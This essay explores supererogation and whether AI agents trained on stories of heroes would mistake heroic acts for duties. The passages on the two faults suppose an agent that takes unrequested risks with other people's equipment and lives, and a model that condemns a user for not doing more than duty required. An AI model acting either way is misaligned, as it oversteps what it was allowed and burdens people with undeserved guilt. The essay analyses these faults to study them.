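# Idealized heroes and moral exemplars as a standard for judging human conduct

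## How a hero's conduct could be mistaken for everyone's duty

In most stories the main character behaves well, often better than the audience would in the same situation. Cultures also hold up real people as models, such as saints, wartime rescuers, and donors who give a kidney to a stranger. Philosophers call these people moral exemplars and their finest acts supererogatory, meaning good but beyond duty. They have argued about where duty stops since the British philosopher J. O. Urmson published his essay "Saints and Heroes" in 1958. The question became practical when computer scientists began to teach machines right and wrong from stories. If the characters in those stories do more than anyone has to do, a machine that learns from them may get a wrong idea of what people have to do.

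Three passers-by might respond differently to a stranger drowning in a fast river. Each is alone on the bank, so none can rely on what another has done. One sees him and walks on. Another calls for help, finds a rope and throws it. The third dives in, at the risk of her life. The story people tell afterwards will be about the diver.

### Four categories of action

Two questions sort what these people did. Is the act good to do? Is it wrong to leave undone?

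| Category | Good to do? | Wrong to omit? | At the river |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligatory | Yes | Yes | Calling for help and throwing the rope |
| Permitted | Neither good nor bad | No | Throwing with the left hand and not the right |
| Forbidden | No, it is wrong | No, one has to omit it | Walking on |
| Supererogatory | Yes | No | Diving in at the risk of one's life |

In the table, "permitted" means only "morally indifferent," though in everyday speech the dive is permitted too, since nobody would forbid it.

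Throwing the rope is a duty because it takes almost no effort or risk and a life depends on it. In *Heroic Supererogation*, the philosopher Alfred Archer discusses Urmson's case of a soldier who throws himself on a live grenade to save his squad. Urmson argued that this cannot be a duty because nobody could reasonably demand it of the soldier or fairly blame him for not doing it. Both reasons also apply to diving in after the drowning man. Suppose the man's sister is stuck on the far bank. She can shout at the walker to throw the rope, and she has every right to be furious with him if he doesn't. She may also, understandably, shout at the rope-thrower to jump in, but he does her no wrong if he stays on the bank.

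Before Urmson, the usual scheme sorted acts as obligatory, permitted or forbidden. The dive fits none of these, which is why he wanted a fourth category. That category is awkward to define, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002) discusses several possible wordings. "Good to do but not bad not to do", from a scheme by the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm, is too weak, because leaving a supererogatory act undone can have a bad result. If the diver stays on the bank, the stranger may drown. "Right to do but not wrong not to do" understates the merit of what she did. "Praiseworthy to do but not blameworthy not to do" comes closer, but people also earn praise for doing their duty, as when the rope-thrower is terrified of water but goes to the edge anyway, and a small favour can go beyond duty without earning much praise. The mixed formula behind the two questions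 above, "good to do but not wrong not to do", avoids the worst of these problems.

Whether diving in to save a man goes beyond duty depends on the circumstances. If the river were slow and waist-deep, the woman would risk only wet clothes, and going in would be as much a duty as throwing the rope. If she were the lifeguard on shift, it would be at least arguable that she only did her job. The encyclopedia raises the same puzzle about firefighters, and contrasts them with a bystander who runs into the burning house beside them. If the current were so strong that she had almost no chance of reaching him, some would say that she ought not to have gone in at all. Urmson also describes a doctor who stays with his patients in a plague city when most doctors would flee. That doctor does his duty, and is a hero because so few others would have managed it. So "heroic" and "beyond duty" are different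 labels, and a person who hears only that a woman dived into a river and saved a man does not yet know which of them fits.

### Inflated standards

Archer reports a fair amount of agreement that a supererogatory act is better than the minimum that morality demands in the situation. Judging that an act goes beyond duty therefore requires a belief about what that minimum is, and the belief can be wrong. An inflated standard is a belief that the minimum is higher than it really is. At the river, the true minimum is to call for help and throw the rope. Someone who believes that the minimum is to dive in has an inflated standard. Someone who believes that the rope-thrower also had to wade in up to his chest has a less inflated one.

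A man can hold high ideals without any false belief about duty. He can admire the diver, hope that he would do the same, train as a swimmer for that purpose, and even dive himself. The sign of an inflated standard is blaming others, or feeling guilty oneself, for not doing something that nobody had to do.

The definition assumes that the true minimum sometimes lies below the best available act. This is the ordinary view, but Elizabeth Pybus, in *'Saints and Heroes'*, her reply to Urmson's essay, denied that supererogatory acts exist. If she is right, the dive was a duty, and a learner who demands it of everyone understands morality better than the crowd on the bank.

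On the ordinary view, too high a standard does harm of its own, even if a person who thinks she must dive will at least throw the rope. Archer and Ridge (2015) argue in *The Heroism Paradox* that people who falsely believe an act is obligatory are more prone to preach at those who do not do it, to gossip about them and to resent them. They quote Kant on the man who "strews all his steps with duties, as with man-traps". Kant's man makes duties of trivial choices (meat or fish, beer or wine), whereas someone who requires the dive makes a duty of heroism, but the effect on their neighbours is much the same.

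### The argument

A story-trained agent is an AI system whose idea of right conduct comes wholly or partly from narrative text. *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016), a Georgia Tech paper, describes an early one called Quixote, built by Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison. Quixote earned reward, the number a learning agent is trained to maximize, whenever it acted like the protagonist of a story. Current language models are story-trained in a looser sense. Developers first train them to predict text, much of it narrative, and then train them further to act as assistants.

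The worry about such agents has three premises and a double conclusion:

- (1) Protagonists behave better than most people.
- (2) An agent that learns from stories takes protagonists as its model of right conduct.
- (3) Nothing in its training separates the admired from the required.
- Therefore (4a) it treats heroism as its own duty, and
- (4b) it condemns the person who threw the rope.

The first premise goes back at least to Aristotle, who wrote of characters better than ourselves, and builders of these systems have relied on it. In *Storytelling Teaches Robots Right and Wrong* (2016), a segment of the radio programme Science Friday, Riedl described protagonists as characters who exemplify the best parts of a society. Asked about television violence, he said that antiheroes are a small minority of everything a culture has produced. Riedl sees this as the attraction of stories, but the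 argument treats it as a problem.

The argument requires a slightly stronger premise than (1). "Better than most people" compares protagonists with what people do, whereas an inflated standard concerns what people must do. If most passers-by would walk on, a protagonist who merely throws the rope already behaves better than most, and an agent that copies him learns the correct minimum. The problem arises only when protagonists exceed their duty as well as the average, as the diver does.

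Premise (2) describes a design decision, at least in systems like Quixote. The premise doesn't depend on fiction. *The Virtuous Machine (2018)* proposes that machines learn by watching real people of outstanding character, "moral exemplars or moral saints", and infer from their behaviour a reward function, a rule that scores each possible act. A machine that learned from the diver herself would face the same difficulty as one that learned from her story. The premise could still fail for a learner that takes in more than the lead character, such as what the bystanders do, how the narrator judges them, and who comes to a bad end.

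The argument depends mostly on premise (3), which a simple system can illustrate. In *Towards Learning From Stories*, Harrison and Riedl (2016) trained an agent to fetch medicine from a pharmacy without stealing it. Each time the agent moved on to a new event in an acceptable story, it received 10 points, weighted by the share of stories that contained the event. It lost one point in every other state. If someone built the same kind of agent for riverbank rescues, and every story in the collection were about a diver who went straight in, the agent would lose a point whether it threw the rope or walked on. The scores would not show that throwing the rope fulfils a duty and walking on is wrong.

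A learner that treats everything a protagonist does as an example of how to behave did no damage at the pharmacy, because queueing and paying are exactly what a customer has to do. But Riedl (2016) had more than errands in mind. *Computational Narrative Intelligence* describes protagonists who enact the values of their culture in everything from eating at a restaurant to saving the world. Paying the bill is a duty, but saving the world mostly is not, and a learner that takes both as examples of how one behaves has no obvious way to tell which is which.

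Riedl's paper also contains a reason to doubt the premise. He noted that people often tell a story because something unexpected happened, so a reader can infer the normal case from the story. A newspaper wouldn't report that a man paid for his prescription. The town talks about the diver for years and the mayor gives her a medal, which is evidence that the town had not expected the rescue of her. The text may therefore show the difference between what is admired and what is required, through the gratitude, the astonishment and the remark that nobody would have blamed her for staying on the bank. Experiments would have to show whether a given learner picks up this difference, and the answer may differ a great deal between an agent that maximizes a hand-built score and a language model trained on a large part of what people have written about heroes and blame.

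### Demanding much of oneself and demanding much of others

If all three premises hold, they most directly support (4a), that the agent treats heroism as its own duty, but they don't fully establish it. Copying the hero's dive doesn't require believing that it would be wrong not to dive. This distinction disappears for an agent that only maximizes reward, because anything short of the best-scoring act counts as a loss, so no act can be better than what the agent must do. But a system that can reason about duty in words might dive like the hero and still describe the dive as optional.

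Reaching (4b), the condemnation of the rope-thrower, requires the further premise that the agent judges other people by the standard it applies to itself. Many people don't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many who perform supererogatory acts say afterwards that they only did what they had to do, but would probably say no if asked whether they expected the same of everybody in their place. Archer and Ridge likewise observe that real moral heroes typically do not judge others harshly for falling short of the heroes' own standards. The diver who says "I had no choice" and then thanks the man with the rope is a familiar figure. Philosophers disagree about whether she is mistaken about her own duty, but she is right not to hold him to the same one.

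The reverse combination is also familiar, and less attractive. Someone who has never been near the water hears the story and asks why the man with the rope did not go in after him. He holds others to an inflated standard that he does not apply to himself. An AI system could easily end up in his position without any hypocrisy. A language model that only answers questions has no body, so the demand to dive never applies to it, but it can still receive a message from the man who threw the rope, who cannot sleep and wants to know whether he did wrong. If it tells him that he should have jumped, that is (4b) without (4a).

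In one case, (4a) describes no error. On one common explanation, which Archer thinks best suited to heroic acts, the dive is optional because it is risky for the diver, and would otherwise be required. A rescue robot that loses nothing by entering the water lacks the woman's excuse for not diving. If such a robot can have duties, diving may well be one of them, in which case a robot that dives every time holds itself to the right standard. It goes wrong only if it concludes that the man with the rope, who would have been risking his life, had the same duty.

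The two faults also harm different people. An agent that wrongly treats heroism as its own duty may take risks nobody asked it to take, with other people's equipment and perhaps their lives. An agent that condemns the rope-thrower leaves him with guilt he does not deserve, and may teach him that throwing the rope did not count and he need not have bothered. Observing one fault is thus weak evidence for the other. Finding the first requires watching what the agent does when it could do a costly good act that no one has required, while finding the second requires asking it about the rope-thrower.

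## Protagonists better than ourselves, from Aristotle to machine-written fiction

Critics have claimed since the fourth century BC that heroes are better than most people. The worry about agents trained on stories depends on a stronger claim, that protagonists often do more than their duty, which few of these critics have discussed. For each critic, it helps to ask whom the characters are supposed to be better than, and in what ways.

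### The *Poetics*, chapter by chapter

Discussions of idealized protagonists usually cite Aristotle's *Poetics*, a short treatise on epic and drama. In chapter 2, he holds that anyone who represents people must show them as better than we are, worse, or much the same. Among painters, Polygnotus showed better people, Pauson worse ones, and Dionysius people like us. Among poets, Homer's characters are better than we are, Cleophon's are similar to us, and those of Hegemon, who invented parody, are worse. Tragedy and comedy differ in the same way, since tragedy aims to show people as better than people nowadays and comedy shows them as worse.

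Aristotle's claim is narrower than the premise people usually take from it. It covers epic and tragedy but not comedy, parody or Cleophon's work. It also compares the characters with Aristotle's contemporaries and doesn't address anyone's moral obligations.

In Chapter 13, Aristotle makes the hero more like the audience. A tragedy should arouse pity, which we feel for undeserved misfortune, and fear, which we feel for someone like ourselves. He therefore rules out plots in which good men fall (we would be outraged), plots in which depraved men rise, and plots in which very wicked men get what they deserve. That leaves the person in between, who is not outstanding in virtue or justice and falls through some error. His examples are Oedipus and Thyestes, neither of whom would set an agent too high a standard of virtue. Oedipus killed his father and married his mother without knowing who they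 were. Thyestes seduced his brother's wife, and the brother took revenge by serving him his own sons for dinner.

In chapter 2 of the *Poetics*, Aristotle says the tragic hero is better than we are. In chapter 13 he says the hero is not outstandingly good, but should be better rather than worse. Heath (2017), in *Aristotle on the Best Kind of Tragic Plot*, reconciles the two by suggesting that Aristotle thought of character as a continuum, which he divided into two or three parts as the argument required. On this view the hero is somewhere above average and well below a saint. Heath also notes that *epieikes*, or "decent", Aristotle's word for the good men who should not fall, normally covers all good people and not only the best. In the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle makes the existence of decent people a condition of pity, because if there were none, everyone would deserve what they got. So the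 people we pity in a tragedy can simply be decent, the kind who can be relied on to help someone in danger.

In chapter 15 Aristotle's first rule for characters is that they should be good. A character is good if he makes good choices, and Aristotle thinks people of every class can do this, even women and slaves, whom he ranks as inferior and base. His example of needless badness is Menelaus in Euripides' *Orestes*. The citizens of Argos are about to condemn Menelaus's nephew to death. Menelaus promises to plead gently for him and then stays away from the assembly. He fails in an ordinary family duty, so the rule he breaks doesn't require heroism.

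In the same chapter, Aristotle compares poets to good portrait painters, who produce a likeness but make the sitter handsomer than he is. A poet portraying a quick-tempered or lazy man should likewise show those faults and still portray him as a good man, as Homer did with Achilles, a model of stubbornness. In the *Iliad*, Achilles refuses to fight because his commander has insulted him, and many of his comrades die while he sits in his tent. A learner that treats everything a protagonist does as an example of how to behave would copy Achilles' sulking along with his courage.

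Aristotle comes closest to setting an inflated standard in chapter 25 of the Poetics, where he collects replies to hostile critics. He says a poet may imitate things as they are, as people say they are, or as they ought to be. If a critic complains that a character is not true to life, Aristotle suggests the answer Sophocles gave, that he drew men as they ought to be and Euripides drew them as they are. Aristotle's Greek has no verb after "ought", so a reader can supply "to portray", which makes the remark about what belongs on a stage, or "to be", which makes it a moral one. On the moral reading, people ought to act as Sophocles' heroes do, and a learner that treats the heroes' conduct as required is taking Sophocles literally.

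In Sophocles' own *Antigone*, the king forbids anyone to bury Antigone's brother, on pain of death, and she buries him anyway. Her sister Ismene refuses to help, saying that they are two women against the power of the state and that she will ask the dead to forgive her. Antigone answers that she will hate her for it. Antigone shows both faults that the argument predicts in a story-trained agent: she treats a heroic act as plain duty and condemns the person who did not dare. She may be right about the duty, since Greeks thought that relatives owed the dead a burial. But Sophocles also lets Ismene defend the ordinary person's choice, and later has her offer to die with her sister. An agent that copied only Antigone would miss that defence and learn to despise Ismene.

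Aristotle gives another reason for caution, which people who cite him on heroes seldom mention. In chapter 6 he says that tragedy represents action, that character comes second, and that most tragedies by recent poets do not portray moral character at all. In his view, then, many tragedies do not contain the examples of conduct that someone might look for in them.

### Good, noble or important

Much of this depends on the adjective Aristotle uses in chapter 2 of the *Poetics*, where the better people are *spoudaioi* and the worse ones *phauloi*. Translators disagree about what these words mean. Ingram Bywater's version of the *Poetics* describes characters "above our own level of goodness", which is plainly moral, while S. H. Butcher's translation, *The Poetics of Aristotle*, describes them as "a higher type". When the same adjective appears in chapter 6, in the definition of tragedy, Butcher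 and most other translators use "serious", so that tragedy imitates a serious action.

Golden (1965), in *Is Tragedy the "Imitation of a Serious Action"?*, objected to translating *spoudaios* as "serious" in Aristotle's definition of tragedy. He argued that Aristotle never sorts actions into serious and non-serious ones, and that elsewhere in the treatise the word describes people. In the *Categories*, Aristotle treats *spoudaios* as the adjective that goes with *arete*, excellence. Golden therefore preferred "noble", and read the definition to mean that tragedy imitates an action that reveals nobility of character. He avoided "morally good" because excellence in Aristotle is wider than moral virtue. For example, the list in the *Rhetoric* includes magnificence and wisdom as well as justice, courage and generosity. Lu (2014), in *Getting Serious about Seriousness*, similarly thinks that "good"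 loses much of what Aristotle meant by a morally serious person in the *Ethics*.

Others think the word implies social rank. Gerald Else, in *Aristotle's Poetics: The Argument* (1957), pointed out that when early Greeks divided mankind into good and bad, they meant wealth and birth as much as morals. The plays fit this reading fairly well, since their heroes are mostly kings, queens and their children. In chapter 13, Aristotle also asks for a renowned, prosperous man from an eminent family.

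What becomes of the premise depends on which reading is right:

- If "better" means morally better, the premise holds for epic and tragedy, up to the limit set in chapter 13.
- If it means noble in Golden's wide sense, the premise holds for some virtues and not for others. His own examples of tragic nobility include Medea, who murders her children, and Othello, who murders his wife. What he admires in such figures is courage, endurance or integrity in terrible circumstances. An agent that learned from them might get an inflated idea of how brave people must be, and no inflated idea at all of how gentle they must be.
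- If it means high standing, the premise fails, because a king need not behave better than his subjects. The learner would then run into a different difficulty. Oedipus has to find out who brought the plague on Thebes because he is its king, and a shepherd who took him as a model would be taking on a duty that came with the job.

The moral reading seems best supported for chapter 2, where Aristotle says in the same sentence that virtue and vice distinguish people's characters. Chapter 15 also supports it, since a slave can make a good choice but cannot have high standing. Aristotle makes rank a separate requirement in chapter 13, partly because a man has to be high up to have far to fall. None of the readings makes the tragic hero someone who regularly goes beyond duty.

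### Lives written to be imitated

Biographers had a stronger motive than playwrights for showing their subjects at their best, since they often wrote for readers who wanted to improve. Plutarch, who wrote paired lives of famous Greeks and Romans around AD 100, says in his life of Timoleon that he uses these men's virtues as a mirror to help him put his own life in order. Like Aristotle, he compares writers to portrait painters. In his life of Cimon he says that a painter with a beautiful sitter should neither leave out a small blemish nor dwell on it, and that a biographer should treat a good man's errors the same way, as shortfalls in some virtue rather than vices.

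Plutarch also included a few bad men. He defends this in the life of Demetrius with the story of Ismenias, a music teacher who let his pupils hear good and bad flute-players and told them to play like the good ones and not the bad ones. In modern terms, Ismenias gave his pupils labelled examples, which is more than the reward in a system like Quixote provides. But he had only two labels, and a learner needs a third to tell heroism from duty, one for the virtuoso whom a pupil can admire without being at fault for playing less well.

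Some writers of saints' lives did supply it. In the best-known scene of Sulpicius Severus's life of Martin of Tours, written in about 397, Martin, still a soldier, meets a half-naked beggar at the gate of Amiens in a hard winter. He has nothing left to give but the cloak he is wearing, so he cuts it in two with his sword and gives the beggar half. Some bystanders laugh at his appearance. Others are ashamed, because they owned more than he did and could have clothed the man without going cold themselves. Sulpicius thus distinguishes the easy act that these bystanders had neglected from Martin's gift, which nobody could have demanded of a man with one cloak.

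Jacques de Vitry gave a blunter warning in his life of Mary of Oignies, written in about 1215. After describing her fasts and the wounds she inflicted on herself, he tells readers that a privilege granted to a few does not make a law for everyone, and that they should admire such things rather than imitate them. The strong premise is most clearly true of saints' lives, since going beyond duty is more or less their subject. Some hagiographers foresaw the mistake and warned against it in the text, though many others did not.

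By the middle of the eighteenth century the worry had moved to novels. In number 4 of his periodical *The Rambler* (1750), Samuel Johnson discussed the new fiction about everyday life. He thought the old romances had done little harm because their knights and giants were too remote for readers to apply anything to themselves. But when a hero lives among ordinary people, he argued, the young will watch how he behaves and how he gets on, and regulate their own conduct accordingly. Johnson therefore objected to heroes who mix vices with charm. He wanted novelists to show the most perfect virtue they could, but not virtue that was "angelical, nor above probability", because people do not imitate what they cannot believe.

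Johnson argued the other way about real lives. In his *Life of Addison*, he reported that the essayist Joseph Addison sent bailiffs to recover a hundred-pound loan from his friend Richard Steele. Some people thought he should have left this out. According to James Boswell's biography, Johnson replied that if writers showed only the bright side of people, readers would become despondent and think it impossible to imitate them in anything. The two positions can be reconciled. A novelist may make an invented man as good as readers will believe, but a biographer who leaves out such faults gives readers a false idea of what good men are like, and they will measure themselves against it.

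Johnson was prescribing what heroes should be like. He wanted better ones because the popular ones, such as Tom Jones in Henry Fielding's novel of the year before, drank, fought and slept around. Aristotle too was partly giving advice when he said that characters should be good. Such rules are evidence of what critics wanted, but only weak evidence of what most storytellers did.

### Power of action, and the realist novel

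In *Anatomy of Criticism* (1957), the Canadian critic Northrop Frye proposed classifying fictions by the hero's power of action compared with ours, rather than by whether the hero is good or bad. He drew on chapter 2 of the *Poetics*, noting that *spoudaios* and *phaulos* can also mean weighty and light.

| Frye's mode | The hero's power of action | Typical hero |
|---|---|---|
| Myth | Greater in kind than that of other people, and above nature | A god |
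| Romance | Greater in degree than that of other people, in a world where natural law is slightly relaxed | A knight with an enchanted sword |
| High mimetic | Greater in degree than that of other people, but subject to nature | The leader in most epic and tragedy |
| Low mimetic | About the same as ours | The hero of most comedy and realistic fiction |
| Ironic | Less than ours | Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial* |

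Frye's scale measures power rather than virtue, but it bears on duty because a person's power affects how hard or risky an act is for him. Frye says that feats of courage and endurance that would be unnatural in us are natural to the hero of romance. If so, a deed far beyond our duty may lie within his. The 1962 comic book by Stan Lee and Steve Ditko that introduced Spider-Man depends on this point. Peter Parker, who has just gained superhuman strength, lets a thief run past him because stopping thieves is not his job, and the same thief later kills his uncle. He could have stopped the man with almost no effort or risk, so for him it was like throwing the rope. The closing moral, that great power brings great responsibility, explains fairly exactly why he was to blame when an ordinary passer-by would not have been. A learner that copied the rescues and ignored the powers would learn too high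 a standard for everyone else.

Frye also thought that European fiction had moved steadily down his list over some fifteen centuries, from myth towards irony. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries many novelists deliberately moved away from idealized heroes, and several gave moral reasons. In *Tom Jones* (1749) Fielding asked his readers not to condemn a character as bad because he was not perfectly good. He saw no use in characters of angelic perfection, since contemplating them was more likely to leave people sad and ashamed than to do them good. Thackeray gave *Vanity Fair* the subtitle "A Novel without a Hero".

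George Eliot's argument is the closest to the worry about machine-written fiction. In chapter 17 of *Adam Bede* (1859), she stops the story to answer an imaginary reader who would like the local clergyman to be more edifying. She refuses to improve him because, she says, if she created a world much better than the real one, her readers would be likely to look more harshly and coldly on the real people around them, who can be hurt by it.

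Flaubert went further in *Madame Bovary*. When the French state prosecuted him over the novel in 1857, the prosecutor, Ernest Pinard, complained that no character in it was in a position to condemn the heroine. His description of the novel was fair. A learner that looked for a model among the citizens of Yonville would find the complacent pharmacist, the timid doctor and the moneylender.

Realist novels still had good protagonists, but their good deeds were mostly smaller. Late in Eliot's *Middlemarch*, Dorothea Brooke finds Rosamond Lydgate in what looks like a love scene with the man Dorothea loves. After a sleepless night, she goes back to comfort Rosamond and speak up for Rosamond's husband. She risks no injury, and nobody could have blamed her for staying at home. Her visit is supererogatory on the definitions used here. An agent that learned from it might expect too much forgiveness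 from people, so even a story without a rescue can inflate a standard.

### Ratings of Victorian characters

Critics choose their examples, and could pick Emma Bovary as easily as Dorothea. Two psychologists, John Johnson and Daniel Kruger, and two literary scholars, Joseph Carroll and Jonathan Gottschall, tried to avoid this problem by surveying many readers. They reported the results in *Hierarchy in the Library* (2008) and later in a book, *Graphing Jane Austen* (2012).

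Researchers put a questionnaire online that listed characters from 201 canonical British novels of the long nineteenth century. Respondents picked a character they knew, classified the character as a protagonist, an antagonist or an associate of one or the other, and rated the character's motives and personality and their own emotional response. A total of 519 people filled in 1,470 questionnaires about 435 characters. The researchers used factor analysis, which finds ratings that rise and fall together, to reduce the motives to a few dimensions. One, called social dominance, combined the pursuit of wealth, power and prestige with an unwillingness to help people outside the family. Another, constructive effort, combined making and learning things with making friends and helping others.

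Antagonists scored high on social dominance and protagonists did not. Protagonists scored higher on constructive effort, and readers liked them more. In a separate 2011 paper, the group reported that personality in these Victorian novels had much the same structure as psychologists find in real people, except that agreeableness, roughly how kind and cooperative someone is, mattered more in distinguishing characters.

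This is decent evidence for the weak premise in one body of fiction, but it has limits. The main comparison is between protagonists and antagonists, and a protagonist can easily be nicer than a villain without being nicer than the reader. The raters also knew these novels well and had had plenty of time to become fond of the heroines. Most importantly, the protagonists stood out for helping others and not grasping at power, which is roughly what most people think everyone should do. The questionnaire had no item on whether a character did more than he or she had to, so the results do not test the strong premise.

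The researchers suggested an evolutionary explanation for their results, in which stories encourage the cooperative habits that small egalitarian bands of hunter-gatherers depended on by making domineering people repellent. If that is right, a protagonist's main function is to show which conduct is acceptable and which is not, and protagonists in general would be a better guide to duty than the argument assumes. But the ratings alone cannot establish this, since a novelist who only wanted readers to care what happened next would have the same reason to make the heroine likeable.

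### Stories written by language models

Language models now write a good deal of fiction, which gives a second way to test the premise. If models have absorbed the idea that protagonists are better than ourselves, the protagonists they invent should reflect it. Their stories may also end up in the training data of later models.

*Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?* (Yufei Tian and colleagues, 2024) is an early comparison of stories written by people and by models. Experts and automatic tools annotated the stories for plot shape, the position of turning points, and emotional tone and intensity. The human stories were more suspenseful and more varied in structure, while the models' stories were uniformly positive and had little tension. These findings concern what happens to the characters more than how they behave, and the models are now old. They do suggest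 that machine-written protagonists face little hardship and so seldom get the chance to be heroes.

Jill Walker Rettberg and Hermann Wigers (2025) looked more closely at what the protagonists do. They asked gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, for fifty stories for each of 236 countries, 11,800 in all. The national symbols varied by country, but the plot hardly changed. The protagonist lives in a small town or returns to one, and settles a minor conflict by reconnecting with tradition and organizing a community event. The stories sanitized real-world conflicts and contained almost no romance. These protagonists are nicer than most people, and organizing a festival for one's neighbours is a small supererogatory act, since nobody has to do it. But an agent that took its idea of duty from these stories would be more likely to expect everyone to do community work than to expect anyone to risk their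 life to save someone. The study used one small model and one short prompt, and a longer prompt could no doubt have produced a different story.

The models in those studies chose what sort of person to write about, but in *Too Good to be Bad*, Zihao Yi and colleagues (2025) assigned the characters. They asked a range of models to play 800 characters in scenes and scored how faithful each performance was. The characters were divided equally among four moral levels: paragons, flawed but good people, egoists and villains. The average score fell with each level, from about 3.2 for the paragons to about 2.6 for the villains. The models had most trouble with traits such as deceitfulness and manipulativeness, and often played calm schemers as openly aggressive. A model's performance as a general chatbot was a poor predictor of how well it played villains.

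The paper attributes this to safety training, which teaches a model not to deceive or manipulate and may make it bad at playing such parts. That is plausible, and it fits the finding that some of the most heavily safety-trained models did especially badly. Another possible explanation is that a manipulator is hard for anyone to play, because the character says one thing and wants another, and the audience has to see both.

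The models' scores fell by less than a tenth of a point between paragons and flawed but good people, from about 3.2 to 3.1, and by about four tenths between flawed but good people and egoists. So the models played ordinary decent people with faults almost as well as saints, and began to have difficulty with characters who didn't care about other people. The Victorian ratings separated protagonists from antagonists in much the same way. On this evidence, the models don't confuse decency with sainthood. But the scores don't show whether they would judge a decent person fairly, because playing a character well doesn't require approving of him.

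### Which genres bear the premise out

The weak premise, that protagonists behave better than most people, holds well for saints' lives, romance, superhero stories and much children's fiction, and fairly well for the nineteenth-century British novel. It also holds for Greek epic and tragedy if *spoudaios* is read as a moral term, though mainly for courage and endurance. It does not hold for comedy, parody, naturalism and most of what Frye called ironic fiction. Riedl's estimate that antiheroes are rare may well be right, but he gave it as an impression, and the ratings cover only the nineteenth-century British canon.

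The strong premise, that protagonists often do more than they have to, holds mainly for saints' lives and for stories of rescue and adventure. Even there, protagonists seem to do more than they have to partly because they have powers or offices that the audience lacks. Elsewhere they tend to be decent people who occasionally do something generous. Language models also seem to write roughly this kind of protagonist by default, but they leave out most of the faults.

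None of these measurements shows how often a protagonist goes beyond duty, but that would not be hard to count. Raters could judge, for each major choice in a sample of stories, whether it was good to make and whether it would have been wrong not to make it. They would need to answer first for the character, with his powers and job, and then for an ordinary person in his place. The difference between the two sets of answers would show how far a learner could go wrong by copying the hero without accounting for his powers and job.

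## What research on real moral heroes has found

Counting how often people exceed their duty requires a working rule about where duty stops. The Carnegie Hero Fund Commission in Pittsburgh has applied such a rule since 1904. The steel magnate Andrew Carnegie founded it that year, after an engineer and a miner died trying to rescue others from a mine disaster. It gives a medal to civilians in the United States and Canada who risk their lives to save someone else's. Psychologists have used its records, and those of other bodies that honour heroes, to study what such people are like.

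### The Carnegie Medal as a test for going beyond duty

The Carnegie Hero Fund's current *Award Consideration Process* requires that the victim's life be in imminent danger and that the rescuer be a civilian who "knowingly and voluntarily" risks death or serious injury to an extraordinary degree. The attempt counts even if it fails. Anyone who bears "vocational or other responsibility" for the victim's safety must have acted beyond the line of duty. Under these rules, the man who throws the rope would get no medal because he risks nothing, while the woman who dives in would be a good candidate if she had seen how fast the river was running.

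People whose jobs involve rescue can therefore still be recognized as heroes, but they must meet a higher standard. The Carnegie Hero Fund (2025) lists 65 recipients for 2023 in its biennial report, and some of them were police officers on duty. Kealii Akahane jumped into a lake in his boots and ballistic vest to find a 17-year-old who had gone in with 50 pounds of weights in his backpack. Judy Arroyo led a man out of a burning house, then went back in to look for his son and suffered burns to her face and hands. The commission evidently thinks that both officers did more than their duty required.

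The Carnegie Hero Fund has changed how it treats rescues of family members. An older, undated version of its rules, CBS News' *Requirements for a Carnegie Medal*, excluded rescues of immediate family unless the rescuer died or was severely injured. In June 2026 the commission honoured Kelby Perren, who had pulled his wife from an alligator's jaws (WQCS, *Stuart man receives Carnegie Medal for rescuing wife from alligator attack*, 2026). The fund's *Latest Award Announcements* include Erik Opal, a 16-year-old who found his father struggling with a man who had stabbed him, and tackled the attacker. Erik believed the man was still armed, although police think he had already thrown the knife away. Erik's only injury was a cut that needed no treatment, so the older rule would have excluded him.

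Most people would agree that we owe more to a father than to a stranger, and the current rule allows for that without making the duty unlimited. Some cases are still very hard. Mason Marshall handed his daughter out a window of a burning house in Ohio. A police officer urged him to follow her down the ladder, but he turned back for his fiancée and their baby, and all three died. Few people would have blamed him for climbing down, but many parents would say he had no choice.

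Mark Laskow, the commission's former chair, worries about a similar problem in a Carnegie Hero Fund newsletter (2026). He says the medal recognizes people who had no obligation to take such a serious risk. But he also remembers two Canadian fishermen who went out in a small boat to save two others in a storm, and he can't imagine them going home and telling the village that they hadn't tried. He thinks there may be a "social obligation to rescue" in such places, and that it should not stop anyone from getting a medal. The villagers might be holding the fishermen to an inflated standard, or people who depend on one another for rescue may owe each other more than strangers do. Either way, a medal is good evidence that an act was heroic but somewhat weaker evidence that it went beyond duty.

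The Carnegie Hero Fund's rules also exclude many good acts that go beyond duty. Martin of Tours would not qualify for giving half his cloak to a beggar, nor would someone who spent forty years feeding the poor. In 2026 the Fund discussed whether an AI agent could earn the medal and answered, "Obviously, not." An agent with no life to lose could not meet the requirement about risk.

### How rare recognized heroism is

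The Carnegie Hero Fund Commission named 16 new recipients of its medal on 21 September 2026 (date from MyNewsLA's *Stanton Man Posthumously Awarded Carnegie Medal for Heroism*, 2026), bringing the total since 1904 to 10,597, or about 87 a year. The four 2025 announcements in the fund's *Award Announcement Archive* list 69 recipients in total. The United States and Canada have about 380 million people, so roughly one in five and a half million received the medal that year.

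The medal count is only a minimum for how many people would do the same, and the true number is probably much higher. Most people never come across a stranger who is drowning with no lifeguard nearby. A rescuer also needs someone to nominate them within two years and enough evidence to satisfy an investigator. The commission receives about 800 nominations a year and has turned down more than 90,000 since it began, many of them for acts that were brave by any normal standard.

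### How researchers choose whom to study

How researchers choose their heroes affects what they learn about them. For *Some Do Care* (1992), the American psychologists Anne Colby and William Damon asked a panel of scholars and religious leaders to help them write criteria for a moral exemplar and then suggest names. The criteria included a sustained commitment to moral ideals, a willingness to risk one's own interests, a tendency to inspire others, and humility. One of the people they interviewed was Suzie Valadez, who fed families living around the rubbish dump in Ciudad Juárez, Mexico. Requiring sustained commitment excluded people known only for a single brave act. Because the nominators were looking for humble people, it is not much of a finding that the people they chose were humble.

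For *The Altruistic Personality* (1988), Samuel and Pearl Oliner chose people for what they had done, interviewing those who had sheltered or smuggled Jews in Nazi-occupied Europe. Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial authority, had recognized most of the people they interviewed as rescuers. It requires that a rescuer took a real risk and did not act for payment. It also relies heavily on survivors' testimony, so a family is less likely to be recognized if the people it hid were discovered and murdered.

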